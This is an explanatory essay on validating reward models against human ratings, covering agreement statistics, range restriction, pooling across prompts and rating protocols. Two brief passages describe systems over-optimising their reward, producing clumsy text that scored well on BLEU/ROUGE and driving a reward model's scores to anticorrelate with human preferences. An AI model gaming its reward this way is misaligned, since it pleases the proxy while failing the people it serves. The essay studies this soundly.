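# Checking a reward model against human ratings: what agreement statistics can and cannot show

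## What the check is and what it is taken to show

A reward model assigns a numerical score to an output of an AI system, such as a chatbot's answer, a summary or a video of a robot at work. Developers use the scores to train the system or to choose among its outputs. The scores stand in for human judgement, which is too slow and costly to collect for every output that training produces. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe reward models as proxies, meaning that a system that earns a high reward should also be doing what its designer intended.

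Whether that holds depends on how good the proxy is. The usual test is to have people rate a sample of outputs and to report how well the reward model's scores agree with their ratings.

### How a reward model learns from people and steers training

Reward models are commonly trained on human comparisons, because choosing between two answers takes people less effort than writing a good one. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used this method in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* to train a model that summarises Reddit posts. Labellers read a post and two candidate summaries and picked the better summary. The researchers then took a language model, gave it a new final layer that outputs a single number, and trained it to give the higher number to the summary the labeller had picked.

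The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects the numbers with the choices. If the reward model gives answer A the score $r_A$ and answer B the score $r_B$, then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the difference is 1, and the formula gives a probability of about 0.73 that a labeller picks A. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the labeller's choice. If the labeller picked A, the loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31, and training moves the two scores slightly further apart. If the labeller picked B, the loss is −ln 0.27, about 1.31, and training pushes them closer together, nearly three times as strongly. Because the formula uses only the difference between scores, adding 5 to every score leaves every probability unchanged, and a score of 1.2 has no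 meaning by itself.

The formula assumes that a person's choice depends only on the score difference and chance. Yu and colleagues warn that this may not match how people choose, and they list alternatives, including one that gives extra weight to critical moments in a sequence of actions. The formula fitted well in at least one case. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) compared its predictions with held-out choices by crowdworkers for the AI company Anthropic. The predicted and actual rates were very close for a reward model trained only on comparisons of helpfulness. A model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly under-confident.

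Once the reward model exists, it replaces the labellers. The system in training receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original system:

$$R = r - \beta \log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(\text{answer})}{\pi_{\text{original}}(\text{answer})}$$

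Here $r$ is the reward model's score, the two $\pi$ terms are the probabilities that the new and the original system give to the answer, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made an answer about 7.4 times as likely as before, the penalty is $2\beta$. The penalty is partly meant to keep answers close to the kind that the reward model learned from. Developers can also use the scores without further training, by generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest score. Bai and colleagues most often generated 16. Either way, nobody reads most of the answers, so errors in the scores directly affect the system's behaviour.

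### The check in its plainest form

Developers sample some outputs, collect human labels for them, compute an agreement statistic between the labels and the reward model's scores, and compare the result with a threshold.

*TrustRoboReward* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) presents a reward model that takes videos of robots as input. The model can score a single robot's progress on a task from 1 to 5 or compare two attempts at the same task, and it can also score or compare written answers to questions about a video. Its training labels came from a larger model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. To test it against people, the researchers drew 1,000 random test instances with human preference ratings and computed Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how similarly two sets of scores order the same items. The correlation was 0.42 for single scores and 0.55 for pairwise outputs.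 RoboReward, the earlier model they set out to improve on, reached 0.38 and 0.49. Their chart marks 0.50 as the "conventional strong-correlation threshold", and they point out that no other model of the same size exceeds that threshold.

GPT-5-mini's scores and comparisons contradicted each other on about 20% of the training pairs that had both. Wang and colleagues rewrote the scores to fit the comparisons, and they defend that choice partly by citing these correlations as evidence that comparisons agree better with people.

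The vocabulary of the check is small:

- A *human label* is one person's recorded judgement of one item, whether a score, a choice or a list of errors.
- The *labelling protocol* is everything that fixes how people produce labels: the question, the scale, the options, the raters and what they see.
- A *reference label* is the single value per item, such as a mean or a majority vote, against which developers compare the reward model.
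- *Pairwise accuracy* is the share of answer pairs in which the reward model scores the human-preferred answer higher.
- *Rank correlation* is the family of measures to which Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau belong.
- *Chance-corrected agreement*, such as Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, is what remains after subtracting the agreement that two raters would reach by chance.
- *Human–human agreement* is the same statistic computed between people.
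- *Reliability* is the share of the variance in human labels that would recur if comparable raters labelled the same items again.
- The *ceiling* is the highest agreement that a perfect predictor could reach with the noisy labels at hand.
- An *LLM judge* is a general language model with a prompt to score or compare outputs. It serves as a reward model when its scores drive training.
- *On-policy answers* are answers sampled from the model in training.
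- *Downstream performance* is the quality of the model after training on, or filtering by, the reward model.

### What could justify a line at 0.50

Wang and colleagues cite no source for the convention. For this test, they also don't report a margin of error, describe the raters or say how well humans agreed with each other. A rough calculation for 1,000 independent instances gives a margin of about 0.05 either way. With that margin, RoboReward's 0.49 is indistinguishable from the convention's threshold, and the lower end of the range around 0.55 falls almost exactly on it.

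A threshold would mean more if it came from what people, or other models, achieve on the same items. Gehrmann (2025) makes such a comparison for summarisation in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*. He prompted several LLM judges to decide whether a source article supports a summary, and tested them on 7,793 human-labelled examples from a dataset called SEAHORSE. Their correlations with the human labels ran from 0.42 to 0.50, while an older model trained specifically for the task reached 0.59. The judge at 0.50 gave the same yes-or-no answer as the human label 73.9% of the time, and SEAHORSE's own raters agreed with one another 73% of the time. So on this task, the judge with a correlation of 0.50 roughly matched people's rate of agreement but fell well short of the best available model's correlation, and neither result could be inferred from the 0.50 alone. These are Pearson correlations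 on yes-or-no labels, and they set no standard for robot videos.

Downstream performance could also justify a threshold, if reward models above it trained better systems than those below it. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues trained a system that generates robot videos, using their reward model and RoboReward. By majority vote, three annotators preferred the new reward model's result in about 69% of 68 comparisons. This is evidence that the new model is better for that purpose, but it cannot locate a threshold, because the result would be the same whether the threshold were 0.50, 0.53 or nonexistent. It is safer to read the 0.55 as a relative result, meaning that the new model came 0.06 closer to the human ratings than RoboReward did on the same instances.

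### Where the practice came from

The feedback papers of 2020 to 2023 used a different yardstick, which was how often people agreed with one another. Stiennon and colleagues measured this because labellers in an earlier summarisation project had approved of summaries that the researchers thought fairly poor. This time the team trained the labellers, gave them regular feedback and monitored how often their choices matched the researchers' own. Labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. On news summaries, which it had not been trained on, the team's 6.7-billion-parameter reward model matched labellers' choices 66.5% of the time, while labellers matched one another's 66.9% of the time.

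*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, has a similar pair of figures. The labellers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. The researchers also divided labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% for the group left out and 72.4% for labellers whose choices were in the training data. Gehrmann overlooks this experiment in writing that the paper contains no evaluation of the reward model.

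*Llama 2* (2023), a report on Meta's family of language models, made the inference from agreement to quality explicit. The developers held out 1,000 examples from each batch of human preferences to test their reward models. They called reward-model accuracy one of the most important proxies for the final quality of the chat model and wrote that, other things being equal, an improvement in accuracy translates directly into an improvement in quality.

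The same confidence appears in newer work on labels from language models. *TaP* (2025), which describes an automatic method for generating preference data, reports agreement of nearly 80% between human annotators on 300 samples and up to 90.33% between a human and a language model. It concludes that the models' labels "reliably reflect human preferences". But the language models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, more than the people did. Labelling tendencies shared by the models would also produce that pattern, and agreement figures alone cannot distinguish shared tendencies from accurate prediction of human preferences.

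### Reward models and evaluation metrics

Researchers in translation and summarisation checked automatic metrics against human judgements well before these papers. Gehrmann credits a machine translation workshop series with making the practice popular from 2007. Its organisers test metrics every year against human judgements of translations. Some researchers later used metrics as rewards. Early metrics, such as BLEU and ROUGE, count overlaps in wording between an output and a human-written reference, and systems trained on them learned to produce clumsy text that scored well.

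Gehrmann argues that a reward model and an evaluation metric do the same job. Each scores the quality of generated content and is useful only so far as the score tracks human judgement. Research on the two has nevertheless developed separately. In his analysis of papers from 2021 to 2025, fewer than 10% of citations were between the two fields.

He also tested CometKiwi, a 2022 metric with 550 million parameters, on the hard translation pairs in RewardBench-M, a benchmark designed for reward models. For translations from English into Chinese, it picked the better version 86% of the time, against 80% for GPT-4o, a far larger general model. For English into German, it reached 68%, one point below the best language model. It fell well behind on translations into English, scoring 59% from both German and Chinese, against 71% and 77% respectively. These results are mixed, and weaker than Gehrmann's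 summary of them, but they are enough to show that a small, specialised metric belongs in the comparison.

Reward models are only partly like metrics. Gehrmann notes that metrics tend to measure one narrow aspect of quality, while a reward model has to cover many tasks and often reflects the policies of the company that built it. Training also optimises against a reward model, which happens to a metric only if someone chooses to optimise against it. It is therefore safer to borrow lessons from translation and summarisation about collecting labels and computing agreement than to infer from those fields that a scorer that correlates well with human ratings will make a good reward.

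### The chain of inference

To get from an agreement figure to the claim that a reward model is fit for training, a developer has to assume four things:

1. The scores match the labels in the sample.
2. The labels represent what these raters think.
3. The raters represent the people whose judgement matters.
4. The match holds on the outputs that training will produce.

Bai and colleagues argue that because their scores predicted crowdworkers' choices accurately, they should be able to predict from a given reward how often users will prefer the trained model. They add that the crowdworkers must represent those users well and that the scores must stay within the range the researchers had checked.

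The agreement statistic measures only how well the reward model's scores match the human labels, and a single sample can give a misleading estimate of that match. When Bai and colleagues compared their reward model, their crowdworkers and themselves on about 320 examples, the reward model's accuracy was several percentage points lower than on the full test set.

Labels can misrepresent what raters think when the instructions are unclear or the raters do not look closely. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test set for models that handle images and text, researchers revised the annotation instructions over several pilot rounds. The share of comparisons without disagreement among annotators rose from 0.63 to 0.75, so part of the earlier disagreement evidently came from the instructions. Bai and colleagues found that crowdworkers often preferred answers containing broken web links, a preference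 that closer attention might have changed. A reward model that learned this preference would score well against the labels while favouring answers that few of those raters would defend after clicking the links.

Raters can also report their views faithfully and still be the wrong people to ask. About 40 contractors labelled the data for InstructGPT, and they had to guess what the users who wrote the prompts had wanted. At Anthropic, researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time. There may also be no single right group to ask. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a large-scale project to curate preference data, found some preferences ill-defined or not universal even under a structured protocol, and raises the question of whether one reward model can capture them all.

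A reward model's agreement with one group does not reliably carry over to another. Suppose a reward model matches the raters on 75% of pairs, and the raters match the eventual users on 75%. The reward model could then match the users on anything from 50% of pairs, if the two sets of mismatches never overlap, to 100%, if they coincide. If the mismatches were independent, the figure would be 62.5%. Real cases can turn out better than that. The largest reward model at Anthropic agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, although it had learned from the crowdworkers. Perhaps training on many people's choices averages out some of their mistakes.

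The remaining assumption is that the agreement will hold for answers that do not exist yet when the check takes place. Training pushes a system towards high-scoring answers, which are harder to tell apart. Bai and colleagues found that accuracy fell as they restricted the test to pairs in which both answers scored highly. Stiennon and colleagues saw a similar fall with ROUGE, which agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from the models they started with, but about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from the model trained with human feedback. Their own reward model agreed with labellers on 62% of those summaries, but when they optimised hard against an earlier version of it, that version's scores became negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

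## Choosing the answers to be rated and the level of comparison

Developers' choice of which answers people will rate can change the agreement figure a great deal, even when the reward model stays the same. The figure depends on how widely the answers differ in quality and on whether the statistic compares answers to one prompt, answers to different prompts, or whole systems.

### How the spread of quality changes the figure

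When answers vary less in quality, a reward model has less variation to track, but its errors stay as large as before, so the correlation falls. Statisticians call this restriction of range. Let $r$ be Pearson's correlation between reward scores and human ratings in a broad sample. Let $u$ be the standard deviation of the human ratings in a narrower sample, divided by their standard deviation in the broad one. The correlation in the narrower sample is then

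$$r'=\frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1-r^2+u^2r^2}}$$

If a reward model's scores correlate at 0.70 with human ratings, differences in the ratings account for 0.49 of the variance in the scores (0.70 squared), and errors account for the other 0.51. Choosing answers whose ratings are half as spread out cuts the first part to a quarter, about 0.12, and leaves the errors at 0.51. The ratings then account for 0.12 out of 0.63, or 19%, so the correlation falls to about 0.44 (the square root of 0.19). Doubling the original spread would raise the correlation to 0.89. The same reward model could therefore pass a threshold of 0.50 on one sample of answers and miss it on another.

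The formula assumes a straight-line relationship and errors of the same size at every level of quality. Pairwise accuracy follows a different formula but moves in the same direction. Suppose the difference between two reward scores equals the true gap in quality plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model then picks the better answer in 98% of pairs with a gap of 2 and 69% of pairs with a gap of 0.5.

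### Similar answers and disputed answers

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured such a fall in *Artificial Hivemind*, using unusually many labels per item. They took 50 open-ended requests, such as "Write a metaphor about time", sorted many models' answers to each request into 15 clusters, and drew one answer from each cluster. They collected 25 ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, for each of the resulting 750 answers. They also collected 25 judgements on each of 500 pairs of answers, with options ranging from a strong preference for either answer to "similar".

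They compared the average human ratings with the scores of six reward models that rank highly on RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs. These were Tulu 3 8B, INF-ORM 70B, QRM-Gemma 27B, Nemotron 70B and two versions of Skywork-Reward-Gemma 27B. They also tested two LLM judges, GPT-4o and the open model Prometheus, each with one prompt about overall quality and another about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

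The six reward models had an average correlation of 0.33 with the human ratings on all 750 answers. The researchers then dropped answers with unusually high or low ratings. On the 598 answers left after the strictest cut, the average fell to 0.21. Tulu 3, the best of the six, fell from 0.46 to 0.35, and GPT-4o with the overall-quality prompt fell from 0.43 to 0.28. On pairs of answers, the reward models' average correlation fell from 0.20 to 0.09 when the researchers kept only the 60% of pairs that raters most often called similar.

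Jiang and colleagues suspect that models do worse on similar answers because their training data mostly contains clearer differences. Restriction of range alone could explain most of the fall. Cutting the outer 20% from a bell-shaped distribution shrinks its standard deviation to about 0.66 of the original, and the formula then turns a correlation of 0.33 into about 0.23, close to the observed 0.21. The comparison is rough because the formula is for Pearson's correlation and the paper's tables list Spearman's. Still, the result is good evidence that a figure from a varied sample overstates what a reward model can do on answers of similar quality, and only weak evidence that models find similar answers especially difficult.

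The results on disputed answers are less consistent. When the researchers ranked answers by how evenly the 25 ratings were spread over the scale, the reward models' average correlation fell from 0.29 on the 120 most disputed answers to 0.18 on the 60 most disputed. When they ranked answers by the share of raters who did not choose the most common rating, the average correlation barely fell, from 0.36 to 0.32. With 60 answers, the margin of error for a single model's correlation is about ±0.25. The paper describes its findings as consistent across selection methods, which overstates the results for disputed answers.

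For pairs, the measure of dispute has a further problem. Jiang and colleagues add the votes for the more popular answer to half the "similar" votes, divide by all votes, and subtract the result from 1. If $A$ and $B$ are the numbers of votes for the two answers and $N$ is the total, this simplifies to

$$P_{\text{disagree}}=\frac12-\frac{|A-B|}{2N}$$

The measure therefore depends only on the margin between the two answers. Its value is 0.5 both when all raters call the answers similar and when they split evenly into two opposed camps. The most "disputed" pairs are those with the narrowest margins, so keeping only them restricts the range again. Tulu 3's correlation fell from 0.40 to 0.17 on the most disputed 65% of pairs, but this drop cannot show whether real differences in taste make pairs any harder for reward models to score.

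### Agreement between people depends on the gap too

Gooding and Mansoor argue in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) that the quality gap between two answers strongly influences how much people agree about them. In the summary comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues collected, raters split 11 to 11 on one pair and 22 to 0 on another. Researchers on that project agreed with one another about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, which were between two summaries sampled from the same trained model. They agreed about 80% of the time on the easiest, which were between a human-written summary and one from a weaker model.

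If the argument is right, agreement between human raters depends partly on which pairs were sampled, as does the reward model's accuracy. A developer who compares the two figures therefore has to compute both on the same pairs. High agreement between raters may also mean only that the pairs were easy.

To test what this means for training, Gooding and Mansoor trained four reward models on 2,000 comparisons each, selected for high agreement, low agreement, a spread of agreement levels, or at random. On a random test set, the model trained on the spread was the most accurate and the low-agreement model the least. On news summaries rated by experts, the model trained on the spread had a higher rank correlation with coherence than the high-agreement model (0.54 against 0.35) but a lower one with factual consistency (0.35 against 0.75). A check that uses only easy pairs could therefore miss some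 qualities that developers care about.

The experiment does not measure the quality gap separately from disagreement, so it cannot show how much of the disagreement comes from the gap and how much from differences in taste. If half the raters love a pun that the other half find tiresome, the two answers will look as close in quality as a pair with no visible difference. A "similar" option helps to distinguish these cases if developers report those votes separately.

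### Within a prompt or across prompts

Researchers on translation metrics have names for the ways of grouping scores before computing a correlation. *Ties Matter* (2023) lists several, of which three matter most for reward models:

- **Within a prompt:** compute the correlation among the answers to each prompt, then average over prompts. For translation, the prompt is the source sentence.
- **Pooled:** put all the answers to all the prompts together and compute one correlation.
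- **System level:** average the scores of each system's answers, then correlate the averages.

The way scores are grouped for comparison can change which metric looks best. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (2024) compares 12 combinations of grouping and correlation coefficient on human-rated summaries. Any two combinations ranked the metrics differently, and the rankings differed more when the grouping changed than when the coefficient did.

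Pooling answers across prompts can inflate the correlation between human ratings and reward scores because prompts differ in difficulty. Most chatbots can name a capital city, but many will struggle with a hard proof. Suppose human ratings and reward scores both rise on easy prompts and fall on hard ones by the same amounts, and this shared prompt effect makes up half the variance of each. The other half of each is unrelated noise. If each total variance is 1, the covariance is 0.5, so the pooled correlation is 0.5. Among answers to the same prompt, the prompt effect is constant, so only the noise varies and the correlation is 0.

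This reward model would reach the 0.50 threshold but be useless both for training that compares answers to the same prompt and for choosing the best of those answers. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) note in *Poolwise* that because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only score differences, training on comparisons leaves each prompt's overall level of reward undetermined.

A more general formula covers cases between these extremes. Let $B_h$ and $B_r$ be the shares of variance that lie between prompts in the human ratings and the reward scores, let $\rho_b$ be the correlation between the prompt effects, and let $\rho_w$ be the correlation within prompts. Then

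$$r_{\text{pooled}}=\rho_b\sqrt{B_hB_r}+\rho_w\sqrt{(1-B_h)(1-B_r)}$$

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found a clear case of pooling inflating a correlation. On 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, an LLM judge's scores had a pooled correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels but a within-prompt correlation of only 0.27. When the judge chose the best of four answers, it achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have. For normally distributed scores, that percentage should equal the within-prompt correlation, or 27%. Some of the gap between 21% and 27% is probably due to the judge's coarse scores, which tied in 67% of comparisons.

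*Artificial Hivemind* contains a similar pattern. When Jiang and colleagues kept the most similar 40% of the answers to each prompt, the reward models' average correlation stayed between 0.28 and 0.33, depending on the selection method. It dropped to between 0.10 and 0.16 when they kept the most similar 40% of the whole pool. Selecting within prompts preserves the differences between prompts, which may explain why the first correlations were higher.

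Pooling can also make a reward model look worse than it is. On HelpSteer2, a dataset of chatbot answers with human helpfulness ratings, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimate that differences between prompts account for 34% to 64% of the variance in six reward models' scores but practically none of the variance in the human ratings. With $B_h$ at 0 and $B_r$ at 0.5, the first term of the formula is zero, and a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 becomes a pooled correlation of 0.49. Readers cannot tell from the pooled correlation alone whether it is too high or too low for the purpose.

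The level of each prompt's scores does matter when developers use reward models to filter training data, for example by keeping the best 30% of a pool of answers to many different prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski did this with HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2, in which human ratings do differ between prompts. The six reward models selected answers with average helpfulness of 3.20 to 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, against 2.83 for a random selection. The researchers then subtracted from each score the average score of other answers to the same prompt, which they had generated for this purpose. This did not change how answers to the same prompt ranked against each other, but the average helpfulness of the selected answers fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

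A separate experiment compared otherwise matched reward models trained with and without information about each prompt's average rating. At the larger of two sizes, the model without this information had slightly higher within-prompt accuracy (76.1% against 75.3%) but selected answers with ratings 0.12 points lower. A preliminary fine-tuning comparison of the two ways of filtering found no difference, so it remains unclear whether better selection of this kind produces a better model after training. Pooled performance is still the right thing to check when developers will choose among answers to different prompts.

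### Averages over whole systems

System-level correlations are often much higher than correlations on single answers. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) reports that for translations into English, the correlation between BLEU, a word-overlap metric, and human judgements was above 0.9 for whole systems and below 0.5 for single segments.

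Averaging can produce this difference by itself. Suppose that 10% of the variance in both the human ratings and the reward scores comes from the quality of the system that wrote the answer, and that the rest is unrelated noise. The correlation on single answers is then 0.10. Averaging over $n$ answers per system divides the variance of the noise by $n$ and leaves the differences between systems as they were, so

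$$r_{\text{system}}=\frac{0.10}{0.10+0.90/n}$$

| Answers averaged per system | Expected correlation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 0.98 |

With 500 answers per system, a scorer that is nearly useless on single answers will rank whole systems almost perfectly. That helps someone choose the best of several chatbots, but it doesn't help train one of them, because all of that chatbot's answers come from the same system. In the example, the correlation among those answers is zero.

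Real scorers also make errors that averaging does not remove. If a reward model favours long answers, a system that writes long answers will get too high an average score, no matter how many answers developers include. *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* (2021) found that some metrics correlated poorly with human ratings on single turns of conversation but much better on whole systems, and suggests that averaging had reduced their noise. But on one dataset, BERTScore, a metric that compares texts by their representations in a language model, had the highest correlation on single turns and performed poorly on systems, so neither correlation can replace the other.

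The number and variety of systems also matter. Two of the datasets in that comparison contain only two systems, and a correlation over two points must be 1 or −1 unless there is a tie. Restriction of range applies here too. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that researchers usually test metrics on very diverse systems, so a metric can score well by correctly ranking pairs that are far apart in quality. It proposes testing metrics on more realistic pairs, because someone who has slightly improved a system needs to know whether a metric can detect the difference.

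### Which answers to choose

For a reward model that will steer training, the most informative sample consists of on-policy answers, which come from the model being trained, generated with the settings that training will use. The reward model will have to tell these answers apart, and they are often closer in quality than answers from a mixture of strong and weak models. Because the answers change during training, developers need to keep drawing and labeling new samples. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE's agreement with human judgments dropped to chance level on summaries from their trained model, a decline that a sample drawn early in training can miss.

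Each prompt needs several answers. If people rate answers one at a time, 1,000 rated answers can cover 500 prompts with two answers each, giving 500 within-prompt pairs, or 200 prompts with five answers each, giving 2,000. The larger number overstates the gain, because pairs that share an answer are not independent and 200 prompts sample the range of possible prompts less fully than 500 do. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that more answers per prompt strengthened the link between a reward model's measured error and policy regret, the amount by which the trained system falls short of the best achievable one. It also cautions that such comparisons can be unfair unless the total number of answers is the same. The benchmarks RewardBench 2 and Preference Proxy Evaluations also use more than two answers per prompt.

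Developers should report accuracy separately for hard and easy pairs, because a single figure depends on the mix of the two. A reward model with 85% accuracy on easy pairs and 60% on hard ones scores 80% overall if four-fifths of the pairs are easy, and 65% if four-fifths are hard. Easy pairs are still worth including, since mistakes on them reveal gross faults.

Evaluators can separate hard pairs from easy ones by which models wrote the answers. Two answers from the model in training make a hard pair, and one of its answers beside one from a much weaker model usually makes an easy pair. Evaluators can also group pairs by the gap in human ratings. It is then better to use some raters' ratings for the grouping and compute agreement with other raters' labels, because otherwise the same chance errors would affect both the grouping and the result. Grouping by rater disagreement is also possible,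 but it mixes difficulty with noise in the labels.

A report should include human–human agreement alongside the reward model's accuracy in each group. An accuracy of 62% on hard pairs is close to human agreement if people agree with one another 65% of the time, but well below it if they agree 80% of the time.

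## Asking people for scores, comparisons or checklists

After choosing the answers, developers must decide what to ask people about them. Raters can score each answer, choose between two answers, mark errors, or tick off facts on a list. A reward model can agree well with labels from one of these methods and poorly with labels from another.

### What each protocol records

When scoring, a rater reads one answer and places it on a scale. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, used a scale from 1 to 7 and told raters to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness. Scoring five answers to a prompt takes five judgments, while comparing every pair takes ten. Scores also record whether two answers are both good or both bad. But each rater has to decide what a 4 means, and a coarse scale cannot separate answers that differ only slightly.

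Raters may also use very little of the scale. In a pilot for *IntelliAsk* (2026), over 85% of the ratings on a 1-to-5 scale were at the extremes. If those ratings were split evenly between 1 and 5, and the rest evenly among 2, 3 and 4, two ratings picked at random would tie about 37% of the time, compared with 20% if raters used all five points equally. A small pilot lets developers catch this and change the scale before they pay for the full set of labels.

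Raters can compare two answers without an absolute standard and can register small differences between them. Their choices are also the kind of label that Bradley–Terry training uses. However, a choice alone does not record how much better the preferred answer is or whether either answer is good. If raters must choose one, the labels also do not show when both answers are acceptable.

Translation researchers often ask raters to mark errors instead. Under the Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) protocol, trained experts mark every error in a translation and classify it by type and severity. A common formula deducts 5 points for each major error and 1 for each minor one. The marks show why a translation lost points, but *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) points out that the score also depends on the text's length. If a text with two major errors appears twice in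 a row, its score drops from −10 to −20, although the translation is no worse.

For a checklist, someone lists the facts that a good answer should contain, and raters decide only whether each fact is there. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, built such checklists for news summaries by breaking human-written reference summaries into short facts. A summary that contains five of eight facts scores 0.625. Raters agree more easily on such narrow questions. But the score is only as good as the list, and false statements that a summary adds don't directly lower the score.

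### Turning ratings into preferences

Bansal and colleagues tested whether scores and comparisons lead to the same preferences. They took 500 pairs of answers written by Alpaca-7B, a small language model, and recruited 26 crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Thirteen rated answers one at a time, while the other thirteen saw the answers in pairs and chose the better one or called them equal. Four workers labelled each item.

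The researchers collected labels from three workers per item. They averaged the ratings and rounded to a whole number, and took a majority vote on the comparisons. They then turned the ratings into preferences, so a 5 for answer A and a 4 for answer B became a preference for A, and a 5 for both became a tie. They counted a pair as consistent only if the ratings and comparisons gave the same result (A, B or equal).

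Bansal and colleagues write in their introduction that the two protocols disagreed on 58% of pairs for humans and 59.4% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, a language model that labelled 42,000 pairs in the same two ways. They seem to have swapped the figures, because their results table gives 40.6% agreement (59.4% disagreement) for humans and 42% agreement (58% disagreement) for the model.

The researchers explain the disagreement by how close the answers were. The average gap in ratings was 1.58 points when both protocols favoured the same answer and 1.28 points when they favoured different ones. The researchers suggest that workers who face two similar answers judge them by whichever aspect of quality matters most to them, and that the format influences which aspect that is.

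In one of the paper's examples, the instruction was to write a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words about two people. Both answers broke the rules. Two of the three workers who compared them preferred the longer answer, which told a small story, and one of those two found the other answer boring. Workers who rated each answer separately checked it against the instructions and gave the longer one a 2 and the shorter one a 4. The paper's abstract describes the opposite tendency, in which denser answers do better in ratings and accurate ones do better in comparisons. The evidence that answers are close in quality when ratings and comparisons disagree is therefore stronger than the evidence that workers' preferences shift in a particular direction between the two methods.

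### How much of the disagreement comes from ties

The results for human workers break down as follows. The shares do not quite add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Ratings and comparisons | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same result | 40.6% |
| Tie in the ratings only | 27.5% |
| Tie in the comparisons only | 17.5% |
| Opposite preferences | 14.2% |

Ties in the ratings alone make up nearly half of the disagreement, and ties on either side make up three quarters. The conversion created some of these ties, because average ratings of 5.67 and 6.33 both round to 6. Workers also gave many answers the top rating of 7, which left no room to rate a better answer higher.

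Ties do not explain all of the disagreement between the two protocols. Among pairs where both produced a preference, the preferences conflicted 34% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Much of what remains could be ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues measured how often people agree on comparisons by checking one worker's choice against the majority of three others, giving half credit when only one side said "equal". Agreement was 62.7%. Applying the same rule to the table above gives 63.1% (40.6% plus half of 45.0%), so ratings and comparisons matched each other about as often as one worker's comparisons matched those of other workers. The two figures are not fully comparable, since labels combined from three workers should be steadier than one worker's choice. Still, they make it doubtful that the headline figure is mainly due to the format.

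A further test by Bansal and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They asked workers to rate both answers side by side on the 1–7 scale, then converted the ratings into preferences. These disagreed with the preferences from the separate ratings on 58% of pairs. The researchers conclude that people attend to different qualities when they see answers together. But noisy labels could also explain the disagreement. If they did, a second round of separate ratings would have disagreed with the first about as often, but the researchers did not collect one.

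### The same people in both formats

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had the same people use both formats, to avoid comparing formats across different workers. They drew 720 items, each a conversation with two possible answers, from Anthropic's preference data. Half were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. Thirty-three graduate students scored single answers from 1 to 5 and, at another time, chose between the two answers or said that neither was better. Two students labelled each item.

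The researchers converted the scores into preferences and computed agreement in two ways. The weighted kappa in the table corrects for chance agreement and penalizes opposite preferences more than a mismatch between a preference and a tie.

| | Same result | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, single scores | 54% | 0.38 |
| Two people, comparisons | 59% | 0.40 |
| One person, scores against comparisons | 60% | 0.50 |

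People agreed with one another about equally well in both formats, which contradicts the common belief that comparisons are more reliable. Dsouza and Kovatchev also conclude that the formats may measure different things, because agreement was weaker across formats than within a format. But it was weaker only after they discarded the items with the largest disagreements, which by construction raises agreement within a format. In the full data, the students agreed with their own labels in the other format at least as well as with another student's labels in the same format, so the choice of rater mattered at least as much as the format.

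Students also tended to disagree about different items in each format. The correlation between how much two students disagreed about an item in one format and in the other was only 0.2. With two raters per item, large disagreements often arise by chance, so repeating the same format might also have given a low correlation. Until someone runs such a repeat, developers have little reason to treat an item as inherently ambiguous just because two raters differed on it once.

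Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) found much closer agreement between scores and comparisons in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a dataset from the chip maker Nvidia that adds preferences to the ratings in HelpSteer2. Raters saw a prompt with two answers, scored each answer on a five-point scale for helpfulness and other qualities, and then said which was better and by how much. The correlation between the preferences and the differences in helpfulness scores was 0.90, compared with Dsouza and Kovatchev's figure of 0.55 for individual raters.

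The procedure makes a high figure likely. A rater who has just given one answer a 4 and the other a 2 is unlikely to prefer the second. The researchers also combined the labels of several raters and dropped the 10% of pairs on which even the three most similar labels were far apart. The 0.90 shows that scores and preferences can match closely when people give them in one sitting with both answers in view. It is little evidence about scores given to answers seen one at a time.

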